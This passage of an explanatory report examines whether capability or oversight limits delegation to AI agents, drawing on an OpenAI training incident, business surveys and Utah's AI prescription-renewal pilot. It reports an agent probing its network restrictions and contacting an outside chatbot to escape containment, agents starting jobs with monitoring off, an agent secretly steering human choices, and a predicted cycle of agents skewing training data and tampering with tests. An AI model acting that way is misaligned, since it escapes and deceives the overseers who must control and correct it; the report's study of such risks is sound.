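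Such a system can work well in a normal week and fail in an emergency. If one incident set off 5,000 alerts that needed human attention, people who handle 50 cases a week would need almost two years to review them. They would presumably work faster in a crisis, as Pistillo and colleagues concede, but the agents could keep acting in the meantime.

### When missing containment stopped the work

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 showed how much depends on oversight and safeguards. The company was training one of its most capable models to find obscure information without internet access. When the searches failed, the agent tested its network restrictions, found a gap and asked an outside chatbot for help 18 times, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes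 later. But the automatic stop had failed, and staff took two and a half hours to shut the run down.

In its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. After the incident on 20 September, it stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

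The models returned to work with less freedom. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that training now takes place without live internet access. The models use a large collection of stored web pages instead. The report also says that teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the containment by trying to break out. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI also built. Before a model produces any output for a research job, the software that runs it checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone orders a stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job has to wait.

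This is closer than most evidence to a clean test of whether capability or oversight is the limit. As far as outsiders can tell, the models did not improve between 20 September and 1 October, but the controls did, and the work resumed. The owner had capable agents and a commercial incentive to run them, but a lack of containment stopped it.

Better alignment could also have removed this obstacle, because a model that stayed within its instructions would not have looked for a way out. OpenAI says it relies on containment during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. And the company was deciding how to train a model, which is different from deciding whether to let an agent pay a supplier.

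The models' capability made the problem worse, because a less skilled agent might never have found the gap. OpenAI had already applied its strictest controls to its Astra models since they might reach a critical level of skill at hacking. A better model can therefore lead a company to delegate less until it has strengthened its controls.

### Why waiting for people becomes the bottleneck

Precautions like these are expensive. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into another AI company's systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new security requirements caused significant costs and delays, and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

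As agents get faster, human work takes up a larger share of a project's time. Suppose a research project takes ten days, eight for work that agents can do and two for human decisions and review. If the agents become ten times as fast, their part takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 2.8. The human share rises from 20% to 71% of the total. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't bring the project below two days. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after the engineer who described it for computers in 1967.

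The benefit of removing people grows in the same way. Cutting human involvement from two days to one would have shortened the original project by 10%, but it shortens the faster one by 36%. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, which suggests that AI companies are already close to this situation. Without the waiting, those sessions would take about a fifth of the time. People could cut some of the waiting without losing oversight, for example by answering sooner or having the agent save up its questions.

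The cost model counts delay as part of the cost of review, and a day's delay costs a company more when its agents could have done a month's work in that day. The company may therefore stop reviewing even if its agents make as many errors as before and its reviewers catch as many of them. In that case, the rise in delegation is not evidence that either the agents or the controls have improved.

Competition adds to the pressure. AI companies expect models to help build their successors soon, which could turn a small lead into a lasting one, so a company that waits for its reviewers may fear never catching up. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the safety gained by cutting data centres off from the internet would justify the burden if only one company did it. OpenAI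 later took a version of that step, and Anthropic had begun to restrict its newer models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

So competition hasn't prevented companies from slowing down, at least for days or weeks. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September the heads of both companies called for slower development, though they disagreed about whether governments should enforce it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That condition suggests the company sees its rivals as a major reason it doesn't pause for longer.

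### How this could lead to a loss of control

Pistillo and colleagues mainly fear that a company will unknowingly hand its research to a misaligned agent. Agents already prepare training data and help test new models. A misaligned one could skew the data so that the next model shares its aims, or tamper with the tests so that nobody notices. The company would then use a more capable model with the same fault to work on its successor, a process they call a misalignment cycle. Anthropic describes a similar danger, in which rare failures compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

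The cycle requires several protections to fail together, but not a sudden leap in intelligence. Tests have to miss the misalignment, monitors have to miss the sabotage, and people have to approve the result. Pistillo and colleagues give some evidence for each. Standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that Anthropic deliberately trained to be misaligned. OpenAI's agents have started jobs with monitoring switched off. In one Anthropic trial, 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting, but that figure means little unless we know how often they would have chosen it anyway.

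These are separate failures, and the full cycle remains a prediction. Pistillo and colleagues also work at Apollo Research, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Apollo's *Reducing the risk* says the company is building a monitoring tool for coding agents. A company that sells monitoring has reason to stress how little of it there is, though the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

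People's control over final decisions may weaken well before any company formally gives it up. If agents choose the experiments, run them, check the results and write the summary, the executive who approves a new model has formal authority but depends on the agents for almost everything she knows about it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies plant flawed proposals among the decisions reserved for people and publish how many of the flawed ones people reject. They found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers who work behind the automated monitors. Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated this human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

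## What surveys say holds agents back

Usage records show how much people delegate to agents, and surveys collect their reasons. Engineers, risk managers and executives give different reasons, partly because they deal with different problems and partly because each survey offers its own list to choose from.

### What builders report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents, 86 of whom were working on systems in production or in a pilot. The interviews and survey took place between April and November 2025. The agents did work such as preparing insurance approvals, helping customer service staff and diagnosing software failures.

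When 29 builders of AI agents ranked five areas by importance, 11 (38%) put "core technical performance" first, five (17%) chose compliance and user trust, and one (3%) chose transparency and governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle to developing agents. This seems to favour the capability answer, but the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the 38% runs from about 23% to 56%.

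The five areas also don't separate capability from oversight. Core technical performance includes reliability, but also speed, computing resources and the ability to serve more users. Someone worried about control had to choose among "system integration and validation" (including testing and security), "transparency and governance" (including accountability) and "compliance and user trust" (including privacy). The researchers also asked how important each area was for development and deployment, not what stops a team from giving its agent more authority.

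The builders did limit their agents' autonomy. Of 60 deployed systems, 68% could take at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 47% could take at most four. When asked what determined the number of steps, builders could choose the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's planning, or preset limits, or say they didn't know. The options didn't include the law, company policy or a lack of monitoring, so the answers can't show how often those were the reason.

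The interviews are more informative because they show how teams launch agents they consider unreliable. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of work in advance. One insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, choosing only how to do each step. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. Three kept them in a sandbox or simulation, away from live systems. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so inside a sandbox with strict automatic checks.

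These teams used safeguards to make unreliable agents acceptable, so safeguards and reliability were partly substitutes, as in the cost model. But a better model doesn't automatically help. One team had to keep old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break a workflow built around the old model's behaviour.

Reliability was also a problem partly because teams couldn't measure it. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal benchmark for their agent. The insurance team, for example, learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

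The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and developers have since released several better ones. Some of the teams' complaints about correctness may therefore be out of date, though a newer model wouldn't shorten an insurer's wait for feedback.

### The projects that never launched

Suppose 100 companies try to build an agent that pays suppliers. Legal and risk departments stop 40 of the projects, 30 more fail because the agent makes too many mistakes, and 30 launch. If a survey covers only the 30 companies that launched, hardly any will call governance the main problem, even though it stopped more projects than anything else.

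Because of this selection effect, the 3% figure is a poor measure of how often governance stops an agent. The 30 projects that failed for technical reasons are missing too, so a survey of deployed systems could understate both obstacles, and there is no way to tell from the survey alone which one it understates more.

The way Pan and colleagues recruited respondents adds to the problem. They used events on AI agents, an online course at Berkeley and professional networks. Most respondents who gave their role were technical staff, who deal with technical faults much more often than with lawyers. Pan and colleagues accept that their sample leans towards their own networks, and offer the results as evidence of how leading teams work, not as estimates of how common each practice is.

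### What executives report

Executives are more likely to know about the projects that a legal department stopped. Between 17 July and 19 August 2026, the accounting and consulting firm EY and the research company Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 people in 25 countries. The sample included 1,606 company executives and 148 senior government officials, according to EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026). All had at least moderate responsibility for AI, and all their organisations already used agents, so this survey also leaves out most large organisations that rejected agents altogether.

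Agents did low-risk internal work, such as searching for information, in 83% of the organisations and dealt with customers in 60%. In 41%, they made or approved material business decisions. For example, 21% let agents initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and carry out contracts.

Asked about barriers to deployment, 55% of respondents put the agent's reliability or judgement among their top three. This is probably the best survey evidence that capability is the main limit, since the respondents decide how much authority agents get. But a barrier in someone's top three may not be the one that stops them from deploying an agent. The category also combines unreliability, such as treating identical invoices differently, with poor judgement, such as failing to recognise a forged letter.

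A more basic problem is that EY's announcement doesn't break down the barriers by whether organisations delegate material decisions. The 41% that delegate them and the 55% that worry about reliability add up to 96%, so the two groups might not overlap at all. In that case, doubts about reliability would seem to hold back delegation. But every organisation that delegates material decisions could also have those doubts and have gone ahead anyway. A table comparing the barriers reported by organisations that delegate and those that don't would help to settle this.

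Only 6% of the organisations EY surveyed said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them, a combination EY calls an "agentic chain of control". Separately, 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, and 52% said they monitored most or all of their agents live.

Among the organisations with all three controls, 54% trusted agents with financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. If the controls caused these differences, that would be strong evidence that oversight and safeguards, rather than capability, limit what organisations hand to agents.

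### Whether controls cause delegation

EY notes that its findings show correlation, not causation. The 6% is about 105 organisations, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 21 percentage points, but several other factors could explain it.

Causation could run the other way, with delegation leading companies to adopt controls. A company that decides to let agents make payments has a new reason to buy monitoring software, while a company whose agents only search documents can manage without it.

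Controls and trust could also have a common cause, such as skilled technical staff. Suppose controls have no effect on trust, and 70% of organisations with such staff trust agents with payments, compared with 30% of those without. If 60% of the organisations with full controls have skilled staff but only 7.5% of the others do, then 54% of the first group (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%) and 33% of the second (0.075 × 70% + 0.925 × 30%) will trust agents with payments, which matches EY's figures.

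Bigger AI budgets may also explain why organisations that use agents more do more to control them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, looked at 92 respondents whose organisations got the most financial value from AI. These organisations were more than three times as likely as others to be using agents at scale in most business functions, and much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised actions. They were also more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI.

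EY's results also depend on executives' descriptions of their own organisations. An executive who is enthusiastic about the company's AI programme may rate both its agents and its controls generously. EY didn't audit the controls or assess whether they worked.

The figures on containing errors may be biased in the opposite direction, understating the benefit of controls. Among organisations that reported an incorrect action by an agent, 77% of those with full controls had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. But an organisation that doesn't monitor its agents can easily miss an error that took effect, so the 62% may be too high.

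None of these surveys tested the causal claim experimentally. A company could do so by giving a random half of its departments better monitoring and recovery tools, leaving the agents unchanged, and seeing whether managers there raise the agents' spending limits. Even taken at face value, EY's figures show that the full set of controls is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting agents with payments. A third of the organisations without the full set trusted agents with payments, and 46% of those with it did not.

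### How other surveys compare

Other surveys of business leaders either found security to be the top obstacle or didn't rank obstacles. The survey with the most fully documented questions is *From the Edge to the Core*, by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, a commercial research unit of the magazine's publisher. Its sponsors were the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services, according to *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents* (Lichtenberg, 2025). McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers people who work on AI governance, risk or investment. Deloitte, another consulting firm, asked how mature companies' governance of agents was. Sostav, a Russian business site, reported on a study by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an IT services company. In the last survey in the table, by the consultancy Avanade, 37% said that AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

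| Survey and date | Respondents | Sponsor | Question (exact wording in quotation marks) | Leading obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, July 2025 | 603 readers involved in technology decisions | Workato and Amazon Web Services | "main challenges your organization has experienced related to agentic AI use or adoption" (up to three) | Cybersecurity and privacy, 31% |
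| McKinsey, December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 people in AI governance, risk or investment | McKinsey | Barriers to fully scaling agentic AI | Security and risk, nearly two thirds |
| Deloitte, published January 2026 | 3,235 IT and business leaders involved in AI | Deloitte | Maturity of governance for agents | None ranked; 21% had mature governance |
| TCS, 2026, reported by Sostav | Over 1,300 executives | TCS | What matters when choosing AI products | None ranked; security, risk and governance mattered more than cost or speed |
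| Avanade, 2026, reported by Help Net Security | 3,600 business decision-makers | Avanade | Biggest barriers to becoming an AI leader | Security, governance or regulation, named by 36% |

At face value, the table suggests that security and governance hold agents back more than capability does, but "security and risk" can include worries about capability. When McKinsey asked the same people which AI risks were highly relevant, 74% named inaccuracy and 72% named cybersecurity. So some of those who called risk the main barrier were probably thinking of agents that get things wrong, a worry EY might have counted under reliability or judgement.

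### How the list of answers shapes the result

The same concern can count as evidence for different obstacles, depending on the survey. For example, a finance director might refuse to let an agent change suppliers' bank details because a forged letter might fool it. She could reasonably choose "reliability or judgement" in EY's survey, but she would choose security and risk in McKinsey's. She would probably pick cybersecurity in the Harvard survey and "system integration and validation" in the survey of builders, because that category includes defence against manipulation.

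A survey's ranking also depends on how many options cover each concern. The Harvard survey offered 16 obstacles, none of them reliability. Someone worried about an agent's mistakes could choose "concerns about data output quality" (23%), "incomplete context from data" or "lack of trust in agentic AI". Cybersecurity and privacy were combined into one option. If the three options about mistakes had been combined too, reliability might have come first.

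A survey's sponsor can describe an answer in a way that suits its product. In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, 43% of respondents named unreliable or invented output as a barrier, making it the most common answer. ChapsVision, which sells AI software to companies, put this result under the heading "The Trust & Governance Gap". A reader who saw only the heading would think the survey supported the view that oversight is the limit.

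Workato's interest is even clearer, because it sells "orchestration" software that connects agents to a company's other systems. In its foreword to the Harvard report, Workato cites the lack of trust in agents and concludes that orchestration is the foundation for fixing it. The survey also included several questions about orchestration. This doesn't make the answers false, but the sponsor's business probably influenced the choice of questions.

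Most of the surveys' sponsors sell advice, security or control software, and almost none sell the underlying models, so they have more reason to publicise missing controls than weak models. This makes EY's finding on reliability somewhat more credible, since its announcement was mainly about the benefits of better controls.

Even a survey's measure of how much companies delegate depends on the wording. The Harvard survey's best-known finding, that only 6% of organisations fully trust agents, refers to trusting them to handle "core end-to-end business processes" autonomously, such as everything from recruiting an employee to that employee's departure. Few companies would give all of that to one human manager. A company that lets an agent pay matching invoices of up to 5,000 euros without approval might have chosen "limited or routine operational tasks", as 43% did.

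The other surveys used different criteria. TCS found that 10% of organisations let agents make decisions in several business functions without human approval. The 20% in the PYMNTS survey includes companies whose agents would still need approval, and EY's figure for material decisions was 41%. These figures can all be right, because a company might let an agent approve refunds in one department but make no other decisions.

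Some respondents may not have been thinking of agents. ChapsVision found that 84% of business leaders had come across products sold as agents that were really sophisticated chatbots. At the other extreme, EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) defines autonomous AI as systems that can perform any intellectual task at least as well as people. In that poll, 97% of 500 US technology leaders called pursuing such AI a high or essential priority, but this doesn't show whether they would let today's agents pay a bill.

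Comparing surveys over time is risky for the same reasons. Tech Brew's *Trust is the biggest obstacle to adopting AI agents, EY finds* (2025) reports that cybersecurity, data privacy and a lack of regulation were among leaders' main concerns in an April 2025 EY survey. In EY's summer 2026 survey, more than half of leaders named reliability or judgement. Companies may have solved some security problems and then discovered how often agents make mistakes, or the answers may differ because EY asked different people and perhaps gave them different options.

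### Why incident counts differ so much

EY's 2026 survey also found that 99% of organisations had experienced at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the past year. This doesn't prove that agents aren't ready, because EY counted anything that required someone to intervene or put it right, including wrong actions that the organisation blocked before they did any harm, and didn't measure severity. For example, a company would be counted if its invoice agent had once tried to pay a duplicate bill and been stopped by a spending cap.

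Other definitions of an incident give very different results. In McKinsey's survey on AI trust, about 8% of organisations reported an AI-related incident, roughly the same share as a year earlier. In a survey by the security company Illumio, described in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, three in four organisations had seen an AI-related security issue or warning sign. About a quarter said an agent had connected to a system without the security team's approval, and about a quarter said an agent had taken an action nobody had approved.

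The twelvefold difference between the samples probably comes from the surveys' wording more than from how much trouble agents cause. People probably take "incident" to mean something serious enough to have been recorded, while "near miss" reminds them of small errors. EY (2025) had found the same figure a year earlier, when 99% of 975 organisations reported financial losses from AI-related risks. Because nearly all companies give the same answer, it can't explain why some delegate more than others.

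A count of organisations with at least one problem also doesn't show how often agents make errors, what share of those errors is caught or how much damage an error does. A company needs this information to decide what to delegate. The count will rise as companies use more agents, even if each agent becomes safer.

McKinsey's result on incident response may be more useful. Among respondents whose organisations had experienced an incident, almost 60% rated the response as satisfactory or worse, and confidence had fallen since the previous year. A better model would make incidents less frequent but wouldn't fix this weakness in how organisations recover from them.

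### Companies that delegate before controls exist

A lack of oversight doesn't always stop companies from handing authority to AI. In Illumio's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

In EY's 2026 survey, 41% of organisations let agents make material decisions, but only 6% had the full set of controls. Even if all of that 6% delegated such decisions, roughly 85% of the organisations that did so would lack the full set. The missing controls had not stopped these organisations from delegating those decisions.

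EY's standard is strict, though, because the controls have to cover most or all agents. A company that closely monitors its payment agent but not the agents that summarise documents would fail EY's test, even though its policy is sensible. The figures also don't cover the 59% of organisations that don't let agents make or approve material decisions, and missing controls could still be holding those organisations back.

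Competition explains part of the order. In the poll of US technology leaders, 85% said their company put speed to market first and managed risks as they arose, and 78% said adoption was outpacing their ability to manage the risks. They estimated that 52% of AI projects started by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight. A risk committee can't hold back projects that departments never submit for approval, so headquarters may believe the company is more cautious than it is.

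In Avanade's survey, 87% of respondents said their company had to authorise AI projects faster to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also said its way of approving, monitoring and controlling AI had to become more effective. A company could achieve both by replacing an approval process that is slow and misses most errors.

More than half of Avanade's respondents said their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. But the survey covered five kinds of technology, including predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which companies were using to automate routine office work long before today's agents. The share was 56% for each of those two and 59% for chatbots and virtual agents. So much of this delegation may be to software that follows fixed rules, whose error rate is easier to predict.

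Executives may also overestimate the controls they have. In Illumio's survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems used data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. In EY's survey, 62% said capable human judgement covered most or all of their agents, but only 23% said they applied it consistently to every one. Even those 23% may not be reviewing agents effectively, since people caught few of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's test.

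Respondents to Illumio's survey largely agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet when they named their two main controls, only about a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other control. An Illumio executive said this is because such limits are hard to write for a new agent and nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has made the agent useful. Illumio sells security products that restrict access, but his explanation fits a common pattern in which companies postpone a safeguard until they understand the agent better and then never return to it.

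### Obstacles that are neither capability nor oversight

Some companies use fewer agents than they could because of cost. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, about 20% of respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and about 10% said that these costs had limited its use of agents. TCS found that 39% of organisations were still working out whether the results of their AI projects justified the computing bill. Better controls could raise costs further, since monitoring an agent also costs money.

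Agents also need information that many companies can't easily give them. In the TCS study, 44% of leaders said important knowledge stayed inside individual departments or was scattered across documents. An invoice agent will miss a supplier's 10% discount if the agreement exists only in a purchasing manager's email. The agent will look unreliable, but a better model would make the same mistake.

Between 2025 and 2026, the share of organisations using agents at scale in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% among those with revenue of at least $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Companies of every size can buy much the same models, so better models alone can't explain why the share grew only among large companies. Large companies have more staff to redesign work, more money for controls, and more routine tasks to spread the cost over. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the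 McKinsey survey, thinks an organisation's ability to absorb change is increasingly the limiting factor.

Companies may even trust agents with more than they let them do. EY's two groups combined imply that about 34% of organisations trust agents with financial transactions without prior approval, but only 21% let agents initiate such transactions. Some executives may have had a hypothetical agent in mind. Others may trust an agent that the company hasn't yet connected to its bank, or that its lawyers or auditors won't accept.

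### What workers and the public want

Even when executives delegate work to agents, employees decide how much to rely on the result. ITPro's *Workers are warming to agentic AI, but concerns over accuracy linger* describes research by the software company Pegasystems in which a third of workers worried about the quality of agents' work. About as many cited a lack of human intuition and emotional intelligence, and three in ten didn't trust the accuracy of AI-generated answers.

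People who overrule AI often do so without having found a mistake. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,700 decision-makers, commissioned by the software company SAS. The most common reason respondents gave for overriding an AI's decision was that it hadn't explained well enough how it reached its answer. They gave this reason more than twice as often as they said the output was wrong. This supports the view that oversight is the limit, because people can't supervise what they don't understand. But a person who can't follow the reasoning may also be unable to tell whether the answer is wrong, so some of those overrides could involve errors that nobody detected.

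Both kinds of doubt, about what agents can do and what people can check, are separate from whether an agent should do a task. A Stanford study by Shao and colleagues (2025) separated desire from capability by comparing what workers wanted agents to do with experts' ratings of what was feasible. For example, a nurse might want to write a message to a grieving family herself, even if an agent could write it. Usage records would show only that she didn't delegate the task, but improving the agent or its off-switch wouldn't change her decision.

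The public's answers also mix capability and oversight. EY surveyed more than 18,000 adults in 23 markets for *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* In the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acted for them without human intervention. Ten percent had used agents to buy products, and 11% let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks. Among people who hadn't yet used such AI, 36% would prefer it to apply discounts automatically at checkout, 30% would let a home security system lock the doors and notify the authorities, and 21% would let an assistant book doctor's appointments.

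Risk only partly explains this order. The least popular example was sending an AI avatar to an online meeting, at 19%, although a home security system that calls the police by mistake could do more damage than an avatar that performs badly in a meeting. People may feel that they should do some things themselves. Only 25% said that making fewer decisions was a reason to use AI, while 57% wanted faster service and 57% wanted lower prices.

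According to EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026), 66% of people also said that human oversight remains essential, and 66% worried about AI systems being hacked. EY links the wish for oversight to a fear that AI's decisions won't reflect people's own values and priorities. For example, a customer might want to decide for herself which bill to pay late, even if her bank has an excellent record of preventing fraud.

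## What public-service pilots and failures show

Few of the executives in these surveys had to state what evidence would persuade them to give an agent more authority, but the US state of Utah had to do so in a contract. Since early 2026, it has let an AI system handle prescription renewals, and the contract sets how many cases doctors must check before they reduce their oversight. Most renewals are routine, but a wrong one can put someone in hospital.

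### How the Utah pilot works

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can waive such a rule for one product for a limited time if the regulator of that field agrees. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lets the health technology company Doctronic use its AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

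Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any of the AI's renewals to a doctor.

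The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Cases covered | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

At the launch, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the AI would act alone after 250 renewals in each class of drug. The signed agreement instead required only 250 patients in total, but doctors would then keep reviewing every case for another 1,000. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes.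 If the groups follow those classes, doctors have to check at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

Phase two gives the AI much more authority than phase one, even though doctors still read every case, because the patient may have been taking the medicine for days by the time a doctor finds a mistake.

The pilot has been slow to reach fully automated renewals. In July 2026, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to switch to them soon. The pilot was still in phase one in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) still described doctors approving every recommendation. The 12-month agreement ended that month, and continuing the pilot required a new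 decision by the state.

### What the first results measure

The state released results from the first five months in May 2026. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows.

| AI's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 (72%) | 655 (91%) | 65 wanted more information, such as a lab result |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 (28%) | 193 (69%) | 87 thought the AI overcautious (31%) |

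The AI was fairly good at telling difficult cases from easy ones, an ability that Rabanser and colleagues found lacking in many agents. Doctors saw a reason for caution in 69% of the cases it escalated and in only 9% of those it wanted to renew. The state office isn't "rushing" to reduce the AI's overcaution, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more.

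A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate. The second review could only raise the original figure of 91% or leave it unchanged, because it did not cover the 655 renewals that the first doctor had approved. A second doctor might have questioned some of those.

A doctor's disagreement with the AI also doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, since doctors disagree with each other. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies to compare how often doctors disagree with the AI and with each other. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That is encouraging, but agreement doesn't prove that the AI was right, since doctors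 can agree on a wrong answer.

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so they couldn't catch errors caused by facts it had missed. If a patient's kidneys have begun to fail and the patient doesn't mention it, the AI's notes will omit it and the doctor who reads them won't know. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which should help with the problem of reviewers working for the company. It will help with the missing information only if the evaluators also look at patients' full medical records or at what happened to them later.

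### What 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is e, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest plausible e, at the usual 95% confidence, makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05 gives e of about 3/n, the rule of thumb used earlier for invoices. For 250 cases, this is 3/250, or 1.2%.

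| Cases without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors this allows in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 10,000 (a 10% sample of 100,000 renewals) | 0.03% | 30 |

The 1,200 is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. But 250 cases without a serious error are too few to distinguish a system that never makes one from a system that makes 1,000 in every 100,000 renewals. A single serious error among the 250 would raise the upper bound to about 1,900, or 1.9%.

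The calculation assumes that doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only a share d of these errors, the bound becomes 3/(nd), so doctors who catch 60% can show only that the error rate is below 2%. For errors that depend on facts missing from the file, d may be close to zero, in which case even a large number of clean cases would not rule them out.

It also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many users come straight back to renew a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions may represent far fewer than 250 people. The original rule of 250 patients across about 190 drugs would have tested each drug on an average of just over one person. Counting by group is a clear improvement, but a rarely used drug can still pass with its group after only a few cases of its own.

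In Utah, review therefore both stops bad renewals and measures how often the AI proposes them. In phase three, doctors no longer stop most bad renewals, but their reviews still measure how common they are among the AI's proposals. Checking 10% of 100,000 renewals would show far more about the AI than phase one did, even though no doctor would check the other 90%. Because the state relies on oversight to measure capability, it has to pay for reviewers before it can find out whether the agent is good enough.

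Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, which pays for two minutes of a doctor's time at $120 an hour. The company therefore has a strong incentive to reach the later phases, and the state has a reason to set the conditions itself. The agreement listed the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but set no pass marks for them.

### What the critics objected to

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the board in May. The objections concern the AI's capability, the quality of oversight, and legitimacy, meaning whether those who delegated the decision had the right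 to do so and whether someone is accountable for the result.

On capability, the board argued that every renewal calls for a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who skip this may stay on unsuitable drugs for years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) partly supports this view. It lists information that a full health record may contain but a record of filled prescriptions lacks, including recent kidney tests, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and a note that a specialist has stopped the drug. The office acknowledges that these gaps matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. A better model wouldn't close them, because it still wouldn't have access to the missing information.

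The memorandum defends the AI renewals on the grounds that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Doctors covering for a colleague approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of most drugs without asking the prescriber. The memorandum adds that about 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so without the AI they may get no renewal. The comparison is fair, but the argument is about access, and after about three months the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

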